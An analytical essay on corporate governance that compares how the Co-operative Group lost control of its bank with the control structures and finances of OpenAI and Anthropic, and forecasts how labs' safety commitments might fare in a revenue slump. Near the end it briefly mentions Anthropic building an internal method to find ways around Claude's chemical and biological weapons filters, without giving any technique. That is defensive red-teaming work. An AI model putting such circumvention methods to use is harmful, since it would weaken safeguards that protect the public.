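Mark Zuckerberg could ignore half of Brad Gerstner's letter because Meta didn't need Gerstner's money. When a firm does need an investor's money, its controller is in a weaker position, because the investor can ask for votes, board seats or a new legal structure and walk away if refused. The controller then has to choose between keeping full control and giving some up so that the firm can grow or survive. Britain's Co-operative Group faced that choice over its bank in 2013, and OpenAI's non-profit board faced it several times between 2019 and 2025.

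### What new money costs

How much an investor can demand depends on what the firm would be worth without the money. Call that value W, the money needed I, and the firm's value once it has the money V. An investor who only wants to break even needs a share of at least I/V. The owner will accept any deal that leaves it with at least W, so it will give up a share of at most 1 − W/V. Here are two invented firms:

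| | Growing firm | Failing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value without new money (W) | 40 | 0 |
| Money needed (I) | 60 | 60 |
| Value with the money (V) | 140 | 80 |
| Smallest share the investor will accept | 43 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Largest share the owner will give up | 71 per cent | 100 per cent |

If every share carries one vote, the owner of the growing firm may keep its majority, especially if several investors compete. The owner of the failing firm loses its majority however well it negotiates, because any investor needs at least three-quarters of the shares to get the 60 back.

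The owner can also sell a claim on profits without votes, as dual-class companies do. Investors who expect a mission controller to spend some of their profits on the mission will want a larger claim in return, or other protection such as a right to veto certain decisions or take their money back. A growing firm can offer these terms to keep control, but a failing firm has very little to offer.

W depends partly on what the mission controller believes. People at AI labs often argue that a lab that falls behind its rivals will have no influence over how the technology develops. A controller who accepts that will see almost no value to the mission in a solvent but smaller lab, and will concede nearly as much as the owner of a failing firm would.

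### The Co-operative Bank's missing capital

The Co-operative Group is a consumer cooperative owned by its members, mostly customers of its food shops and other businesses. Until 2013 it owned all of the Co-operative Bank. Since 1992 the bank had published an Ethical Policy, shaped by polls of its customers, that set out which businesses it would refuse to serve. Early examples included arms dealers.

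In 2009 the bank merged with Britannia, a mortgage lender, and took on commercial property loans that later went bad. Euromoney reported an operating loss of £458 million for the first half of 2013, after the bank wrote off £496 million on its loans. In June the bank disclosed that it needed another £1.5 billion of capital, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything.

The Group could not supply the whole sum. Its first plan asked the bank's bondholders to exchange their bonds partly for shares, but left the Group as majority owner. A group of bondholders led by two American funds, Aurelius and Silver Point, held out for better terms, at some risk to themselves. According to the law firm Weil, the final offer came with a warning that without a deal the bank would probably enter a rescue process run by the authorities and the bonds would become worthless. But the Group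 would also have lost its bank, and it had nowhere else to find the money.

Under the deal announced in November 2013, one class of bondholders received about 70 per cent of the Co-operative Bank's shares. The Co-operative Group's old shares were in effect worthless, and it received about 30 per cent in return for new capital. The Co-operative Group (2013) put its contribution at £462 million, including £129 million to protect small investors, while the bondholders added £125 million in cash on top of the bonds they surrendered. The Group had therefore given up control to save the bank. The Co-operative Bank later described management's task that year as keeping the bank alive.

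### Writing the values into the constitution

The Group tried to save the bank's commitments by writing them into the bank's articles of association, a British company's constitution. Weil describes a new duty to do business in line with co-operative values, and a Values and Ethics Committee, made up mainly of independent directors, to set the ethical policies. Nobody could change these provisions without the Group's consent while it held at least 20 per cent of the shares.

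That condition tied the protection to a stake that would shrink the next time the bank ran short of capital. The bank soon found more legal and conduct problems to pay for, and it needed money again in 2014 and 2017.

| Date | Group's share of the bank | Group's veto over the values clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 rescue | 100 per cent | Not needed |
| After the 2013 rescue | About 30 per cent | In force |
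| May 2014 | About 20 per cent | At the threshold |
| September 2017 | About 1 per cent | Lapsed |
| Shortly afterwards | None | Lapsed |

According to the encyclopedia article *Cooperative Bank*, investors who put in £250 million of new equity in 2017 received 68 per cent of the bank, and bondholders who gave up £426 million of bonds received 17 per cent. By then the bank had lost £2.6 billion since its crisis began.

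The customer campaign group Save Our Bank complained in its *Press Release* (2013) that the proposed articles did not mention the Ethical Policy, but the bank wrote in a later report that the articles had incorporated the policy since November 2013. The current text, The Co-operative Bank's *Articles of Association* (2025), shows how both could think they were right. Directors must have regard to the "ethical policies as approved and adopted by the board from time to time". The bank therefore has to have ethical policies, but its board decides what is in them.

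The other wording is equally loose. The bank must follow co-operative values "to the extent practicable", and the committee that recommends the policies to the board must consider the bank's need to be profitable. Weil wrote in 2013 that the committee would set the policies itself. Most of the committee's members must be non-executive directors, but the articles don't require them to be independent. The original articles did, if Weil's summary was exact. The chair of the board also chairs the committee.

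### Whether the policy outlived its owner

The Ethical Policy has survived. The bank polled its customers about the policy in 2021, four years after the Group had left, when private equity and other investment firms owned the bank. By then the veto had lapsed, and under British company law shareholders with three-quarters of the votes could have deleted the values clauses. They amended the articles several times but left the clauses in.

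It is harder to tell how strictly the bank applies the policy. It refused three of the 297 businesses that staff referred for ethical screening in 2025, according to the Customer Union for Ethical Banking, which grew out of Save Our Bank. In 2011 and 2012, the last full years under the Group, it refused 35 and 42. The bank replied that more applicants now know about the policy, and that it concentrates on smaller businesses, which are less likely to break it. The second reason is convincing, since the bank did drop much of its corporate lending after the crisis. Still, a fall of more than 90 per cent in refusals is large, and outsiders can't tell whether laxer screening contributed to it.

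An outside audit could settle this. Specialist auditors used to check the bank's screening decisions, but the union says those audits took place before 2012, so the new owners can't be blamed for ending them. The bank told the union two years ago that it had begun to bring back independent review, but said this year that it was still considering the matter. A firm can easily weaken a commitment without changing its text if nobody checks how the firm applies it, just as it can easily cut safety spending that doesn't appear in its accounts.

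Coventry Building Society, a lender owned by its members, bought the Co-operative Bank for £780 million on 1 January 2025. The campaigners welcomed the purchase as a return to mutual ownership. Coventry's *Sustainability Report 2025* names the Ethical Policy as one of two guides for the combined group. However, Coventry also moved its own net-zero target from 2040 to 2050, the date the bank was already using. The customers' union had hoped the bank would adopt 2040.

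The bank's whole business is due to move into Coventry on 1 January 2027 (Hadfield, 2026, *High Court approves transfer of Co-op Bank to Coventry Building Society*). The bank's name will continue as a brand, but the values clauses written into its articles in 2013 will no longer govern the business, because a company's articles bind only that company. The bank's first answers to customers' questions about the transfer did not mention the Ethical Policy. After the union complained, the bank added a promise that Coventry would build the policy into its own governance and that members could take part in a consultation on an updated version in 2027, according to the Customer Union for Ethical Banking's *Newsletter 13 November 2026* (2026).

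The commitment has therefore lasted nine years without its guardian, longer than a sceptic in 2013 might have expected of a bank owned by hedge funds. The legal wording is probably only part of the reason. Weil noted at the time that the bank saw its values as a way to stand out from its competitors. Turning away three businesses a year costs very little, so owners who wanted only profit had good reason to keep a promise that attracted customers. The bank's history is much weaker evidence about whether a written promise would survive if keeping it cost a large part of the firm's income.

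### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders believed it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than donors were likely to give, and a charity has no shares to sell. They set up a company under the non-profit that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

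The non-profit's board kept complete control. Only a minority of its directors could have a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and received no vote on the board. At this stage OpenAI was like the growing firm in the table above, selling a claim on profits while keeping all the votes.

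In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, at a company valuation of $86 billion, that now looked doubtful. Altman was back in five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

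No investor had outvoted the board. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, had offered them jobs. If they had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company. Critics blame the board for explaining the dismissal poorly, and a better explanation might have kept more of the staff on its side. Even so, the board's legal right to choose the chief executive was of little use when it could not replace the staff or the computing power.

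### Funding tied to restructuring

Investors' later money came with conditions about OpenAI's structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

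OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return for giving up control, the non-profit would have received money for its charitable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Both attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents the people a charity is meant to help, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

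In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI changed the plan and announced that the non-profit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. In its later *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

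SoftBank's deadline probably helped the attorneys general. A year-long lawsuit could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, so they could ask for a lot in return for agreeing not to object. The investors still went ahead even though the non-profit kept its votes. They seem to have cared more about the caps on their profits than about who chose the directors.

### What the non-profit kept

Under the two agreements of October 2025, only the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) attaches these rights to a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, agree to be sold, or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation can also use the company's research, models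 and staff for its own work without paying.

The safety terms go further than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but may attend all board meetings and must receive the same information as the directors.

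These powers have limits. The strict duty applies only if the directors recognise a decision as a matter of safety, and they might treat the timing of a product launch, or how much computing power safety researchers get, as ordinary business. The agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for removing them, so others could share the power of removal. The Foundation's board is also free to give up its Class N shares.

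### What the non-profit gave up

The Foundation's main concession was to give up its claim to profit above the caps in exchange for an ordinary stake of about 26 per cent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. To illustrate the change with an invented and much simplified example, suppose the investors' capped claims total 500 and are paid before the non-profit receives anything.

| Total profit paid out | Non-profit's share with caps | Non-profit's share with a 26 per cent stake |
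|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 104 |
| 676 | 176 | 176 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 520 |

The Foundation is better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. Its right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years narrows the gap. Altman argued that the caps suited a world in which one company might dominate the most advanced AI, but that many strong companies were now competing.

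Removing the caps also affects incentives. Under the caps, investors who had reached their limit had nothing more to gain from pushing for profit. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, each extra unit of money would have been worth less to the people pressing for it. The limit was distant, but it would have applied in the case where an AI company would be most powerful.

Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as a supplier. Contracts like these can give a partner a great deal of influence even if it has no vote on directors.

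The coalition Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still thought it contrary to the charity's mission.

### Nine directors on two boards

Critics mostly object to who holds these powers. As of late 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government adviser. The agreement with California required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation said he would also join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In July it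 had appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

The sharpest criticism comes from a campaign scorecard, *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements. It is meant to persuade, and its authors had already written to Bonta in May to complain about the board. They concede that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but say it has missed the intent behind them. They also list deals with companies in which some OpenAI directors have personal stakes, which they call a pattern of self-dealing. Such stakes create conflicts of interest that justify scrutiny, but they don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal.

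Another charge in the scorecard is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. This refers to the wording of the non-profit's published mission statement. California's agreement holds the Foundation to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. Dropping the word did not change that legal duty, though it and the changes to OpenAI's safety teams may still be signs of the company's priorities.

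Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman is a weak counterexample because the board could not make it last.

OpenAI's safeguards are largely in the terms it signed. Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duty to the mission, and most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. On safety, directors may not consider profit at all, whichever board they are sitting on. The training is a weak safeguard because the company's own compliance officer helps to provide it. The ban on considering profit is better, but someone has to notice a breach and enforce the ban, and nine of the 11 people best placed to notice would be judging their own conduct.

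Some overlap between the two boards can be useful. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation and its fully independent board. That contrast is weaker now that Lars Rebien Sørensen chairs both the foundation and its company. But at Novo Nordisk one person represents the foundation's interests in the company, while at OpenAI nearly the whole controlling board also has a duty to the business. If OpenAI's two boards disagreed about a sale or a share issue, the two independent directors could not win a vote.

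### Losses and the cost of growth

The Co-operative Group lost control of its bank because the bank had lost money. The only alternative was the bank's collapse, so the Group gave up its votes and secured what written commitments it could. OpenAI's non-profit was under pressure from the cost of growth. It could have refused the conditions and run a smaller lab with less computing power, but chose not to. It had enough bargaining power to give up profits and keep its votes. Its leaders had first proposed giving up the votes as well, but two public officials stopped them.

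Eldar and Ørberg argue that non-profit control becomes fragile when a firm pursues a broad social goal while relying on outside capital, and give OpenAI as their example. OpenAI's proposal supports their argument, but the outcome supports it less clearly. The Co-operative Bank's customers had no official with a legal duty to defend the Ethical Policy, only a campaign group that won clarifications but could not block a deal.

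Both controllers also made their concessions in stages. The Group's stake fell three times in four years, and OpenAI went from a charity to a capped-profit company to one with ordinary shares in six years. Each step was easier to defend than making the whole change at once, because the firm had become more dependent on outside money by the time it took that step.

OpenAI's safeguard is better designed in one respect. The Group's veto depended on owning a fifth of the bank, so every share issue brought it closer to lapsing, whereas the Foundation's rights come with its Class N shares and aren't diluted when OpenAI sells ordinary shares. The safeguard is most vulnerable in a rescue. If OpenAI ran out of money and an investor demanded the Class N shares in return for saving it, the Foundation's board, with its nine shared directors, would decide. California's attorney general would be entitled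 to 21 days' notice.

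## Who controls the AI labs and how well they could absorb a fall in revenue

The OpenAI Foundation would have to choose between keeping its votes and accepting a rescue only if OpenAI ran short of money. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but Anthropic does because it listed its shares in November 2026, so we can check Anthropic's defences in the most detail. In older companies, the outcome depended on who could overrule the controller, how large the company's financial buffer was, how much spending it could stop, whether it needed outside money and whether its promises were binding.

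### Five classes of share

Anthropic describes its five classes of common stock in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its listing documents.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
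| F | The seven founders, through a joint company (a single share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells, so the founders, unlike an enterprise foundation, can raise as much money as investors will give them without risking their majority.

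The seven founders don't have to own much of the company either. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they all do, together they will own roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic. Each founder's stake would still be worth about $4 billion at the listing price, so a fall in the share price would matter to them.

The founders' control has two weak points. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders. Seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but six can tie even if all of them vote. A disagreement over whether to put safety ahead of growth could therefore leave the decision to public shareholders. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share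 has no expiry date.

### Who can overrule the trust

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats and the trust fills the other four. One of those four needs an additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

An empty seat weakens the trust in the same way. According to loops, the trust had filled three of its four board seats in early October. The trust and the shareholders had therefore chosen equal numbers of directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

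The trust has four trustees and one vacancy. Neil Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Poor financial results would not easily frighten these trustees, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

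The 50.1 per cent held by Anthropic's founders does not let them choose the trust's directors. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can overrule the trust only if the employees vote with them. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote.

The founders and employees who can overrule the trust own shares, so they would lose most from an expensive safety measure, while the trustees are meant to have no financial stake. However, the founders can't overrule the trust without the employees, many of whom joined because of Anthropic's mission and could refuse to support founders who wanted to abandon it. I would expect them to refuse if the company were healthy, but I am much less sure they would if their shares had lost half their value.

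Anthropic's legal duty is also looser than OpenAI's, because its directors may weigh safety against investors' interests.

### What Anthropic has

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit on 30 September 2026 (Nolan, 2026). In November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and the proceeds that go to existing shareholders. Added to the September figure, that makes roughly $264 billion.

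Google and AMD, which supply Anthropic with computing capacity or chips, had already agreed to provide $12.5 billion of the $117 billion later, if certain conditions were met. Getting the money early helped Anthropic, because some of those conditions would have been hardest to meet in a slump. Google can still put in another $10 billion, but part of its commitment depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses them.

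Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes at 9 per cent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic postponed $10 billion of rent this way for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion.

### What Anthropic owes

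Published totals for Anthropic's future payments range from $417 billion to $901 billion. They mostly differ because they count different things.

| Total ($ billion) | Published | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 417 | 26 October | Leases of computing equipment and infrastructure |
| At least 475 | 26 October | Purchases of cloud computing |
| Up to 750 | 26 October | Cloud purchases and leases of chips |
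| About 800 | 28 October | A rounded total for all the October commitments |
| 895.4 | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| 900.9 | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Anthropic left the total blank in October, so readers estimated it from the individual contracts. The lease figure comes from *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), and the next two come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The $800 billion figure is from Mowshowitz. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the first official total, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the second. The October figures for leases and cloud purchases add up to $892 billion, so together they probably make up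 the official total, and Kahn's $750 billion probably leaves out some leases.

The official total is the best one to use, but it covers almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of it in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

Some of the $895.4 billion may never fall due. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion either depends on events such as a supplier finding finance or is committed under contracts that can be ended. But only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first year.

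Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much more easily than Anthropic can cut its own. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in a single year.

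### If revenue fell by a third

Suppose Anthropic's revenue had fallen by a third on 1 October 2026 and stayed there. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year, four times the third-quarter figure, and drops to $45.2 billion.
- Anthropic pays the $70.7 billion that falls due in the first year.
- Its other cash costs start at $18.2 billion a year.
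- It begins with $264 billion, including the listing money and the whole credit line, and raises nothing more.
- Tax, interest and the Broadcom notes are left out.

The third figure is my estimate. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter, so its costs were 85 per cent of its $17.0 billion revenue, or $14.4 billion, excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, which leaves about $4.55 billion a quarter for salaries and everything else.

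Anthropic can cut very little of its computing bill within a year. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) explains that its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

The exception is SpaceX, whose computing capacity will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once it is all delivered. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the two contracts once their initial periods are over, in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the first year leaves only about $20 billion for SpaceX, roughly the cost of staying until Anthropic can leave. I therefore assume that the $70.7 billion includes SpaceX payments only up to that point. Staying until September would cost another $12 billion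 to $19 billion.

I assume that Anthropic avoids all $4.3 billion of conditional payments and, halfway through the year, cuts its other costs by a third.

| Year to September 2027 ($ billion) | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls by a third, no cuts | Revenue falls by a third, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Contracted payments | 70.7 | 70.7 | 66.4 |
| Other cash costs | 18.2 | 18.2 | 15.2 |
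| Shortfall | 21.1 | 43.7 | 36.4 |

Even if its revenue held steady, Anthropic would spend $21 billion more than it earned. It needs revenue about 31 per cent above the third-quarter rate to break even on these contracts. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, but Anthropic expects growth to slow.

A one-third fall in revenue would use up about a seventh of the cash in the first year. The shortfall would then grow, because the remaining payments to the end of 2030 come to $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year if spread evenly. With revenue still at $45.2 billion and other costs at $12.1 billion, the shortfall would reach $84 billion a year, and the cash would run out around the middle of 2030. Without the listing, it would have run out about 17 months earlier.

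The date is a rough estimate. Payments will probably rise over the period, which would make the money last longer. Paying chip rent with Broadcom's notes could add another six months. In the best case, all of the conditional payments would be due before 2031 and Anthropic would avoid them. The shortfall would then be about $20 billion a year, and the cash would last well into the 2030s. But investors and lenders would look ahead and might stop providing money long before 2030.

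With the layoffs in the table, Anthropic would run out of cash only about three months later, even though they save about $7 billion in the first year and lower costs after that. If Anthropic spent $500 million a year on safety staff, an invented figure, dismissing all of them would close little more than 1 per cent of the first-year gap. Anthropic therefore could not credibly claim in 2027 that it could no longer afford safety research.

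A slump could make some safety work cheaper. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. If customers left, Anthropic would still be paying for the computers they had used, and safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost. Researchers who build more capable models could use them too, and would have the stronger case for getting them in a company that needed a better product.

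Commitments that cost sales would come under much more pressure if revenue fell. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Turning such customers away is easy when others are waiting to buy. So is delaying the release of a finished model to test it, which costs more in lost sales than the testing does.

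### OpenAI's need for money

OpenAI has submitted its listing documents confidentially, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for it. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Both figures are out of date. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that annualised revenue rose by 20 per cent between June and July 2026.

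Investors have become less generous. In its latest funding round, OpenAI raised less than half of the $30 billion it wanted, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it sought, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic's listing a few weeks later valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

This is closer to a commercial crisis than anything in Anthropic's accounts, though still some way from one. A company that can raise several billion dollars at such a price has not lost access to capital. But OpenAI depends on private investors for now, because it has put off its listing until 2027 or later. Altman told Fortune in September that it would be a bad time to go public, given "everything happening with safety".

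That may be true, and delaying for safety's sake would be costly. But the delay also suited OpenAI commercially, because public investors would have asked the same awkward questions about spending that private ones were asking by the autumn. Altman gave the explanation before the disappointing round became public, which makes it slightly more credible.

If money became scarcer, I expect OpenAI would accept a lower price and offer better financial terms before giving up the Foundation's right to appoint directors, as it did when it gave up the profit caps.

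### Labs with another business behind them

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta can pay for AI from advertising. In 2024, Alphabet made an operating profit of $112 billion and Meta $69 billion. A loss the size of Anthropic's $36 billion shortfall would have taken about a third of Alphabet's profit and half of Meta's, and neither would have needed an outside rescue.

The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, can outvote all other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of Meta's, and Elon Musk holds most of SpaceX's. None of them answers to a trust or foundation that could hold them to a safety promise they no longer want to keep. They are also in the best position to keep an expensive promise if they choose to.

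SpaceX could absorb a fall in AI revenue less easily than its other businesses and cash suggest. It sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and its listing in June 2026 raised $75 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But a single customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could leave with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue just as xAI's sales weakened.

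| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Page and Brin | Zuckerberg | Musk |
| Who can overrule them | Founders and employees together | Nobody by vote, though staff did so in 2023 by threatening to leave | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Main buffer | About $264 billion, including credit | Not public | Advertising profits | Advertising profits | Launches, satellites and listing money |
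| Fixed payments | $70.7 billion in a year | Large, details not public | Large, but profits cover them | Large, but profits cover them | Large |
| Need for new capital | None for several years, unless it keeps expanding | High | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it with profit | Consider only the mission | No special duty | No special duty | No special duty |

The two labs with mission controllers have the weakest finances because they have no older business to support them. Anthropic's buffer makes up for much of this. Danish foundations keep their companies safe by borrowing little, but Anthropic has signed contracts that work much like debt, since it owes fixed sums on fixed dates whatever its sales are. Injuries at ordinary American companies were associated with debt but not with cash, which is a reason not to be too reassured by the $264 billion.

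### Predictions

These predictions follow from the older evidence and the arithmetic above. The probabilities are my own guesses. A slump here means that quarterly revenue falls to at least 20 per cent below its earlier peak before the end of 2028.

If Anthropic has a slump while it still rents from SpaceX, it will probably (75 per cent) give notice on at least one of its two SpaceX contracts before it announces that it will cut more than a tenth of its staff. Those contracts are the only large expense that it can end quickly.

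I think there is an 85 per cent chance that neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation will give up its right to choose directors in return for money while its company can still pay a year's contracted bills. The Co-operative Group gave up control of its bank only when the bank was failing, and OpenAI's investors settled for better financial terms rather than control. A single funding deal that removed or weakened either right while the company could still pay those bills would prove me wrong, even without a slump.

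In the first year of a slump at Anthropic, the trust will probably not remove a director whom the founders want to keep (90 per cent likely). The OpenAI board's experience in 2023 would make trustees hesitate. If the trust did remove one, and the founders and employees let the decision stand, that would be the best evidence yet that a mission controller at an AI lab can act against the people who run the lab.

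If any of the five companies goes through a slump, I think there is a 60 per cent chance that its published safety policy will still be in force a year later but outside testers will report having less time or access than before. Organisations in trouble tend to cut what few people can see. The Co-operative Bank, for example, kept its Ethical Policy while refusing far fewer businesses. My forecast would be wrong if testers reported equal or better access, or if a company openly withdrew its policy. I am least confident in this forecast because new state laws on safety reporting may protect testing as well as the published policy.

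## What AI labs have done with safety commitments under commercial pressure

No leading AI lab has yet been through a sustained fall in revenue, so the forecasts about a slump remain untested. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, according to 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

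The pressure on these labs has come from rivals, from the need for capital and, in one case, from a customer that threatened to leave. Each time, the company could have afforded to keep its promise, at least for a while. The episodes are therefore better evidence of what the labs' leaders wanted than of what they would do if money ran out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise was unusual because it specified in advance when the company would have to stop.

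Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025, on 31 March and 14 May, and kept the promise to pause both times. The March revision mainly added and divided capability thresholds. The May revision came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model under Anthropic's third level of safeguards. It narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). There is a technical case for leaving insider theft to a higher level, because it is hard to prevent. The timing is harder to defend, because a standard does little to restrain a release if the company can narrow it the week before.

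In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt if a model crossed a threshold and the company was not sure of its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of the policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred a more flexible response rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

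In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early.

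That is useful safety work. But Anthropic set its own goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it at the time, and judged in its own report whether it had succeeded. Missing the goal would have been embarrassing, but under the old policy, reaching a threshold without safeguards would have stopped the company's main business.

### The argument against pausing alone

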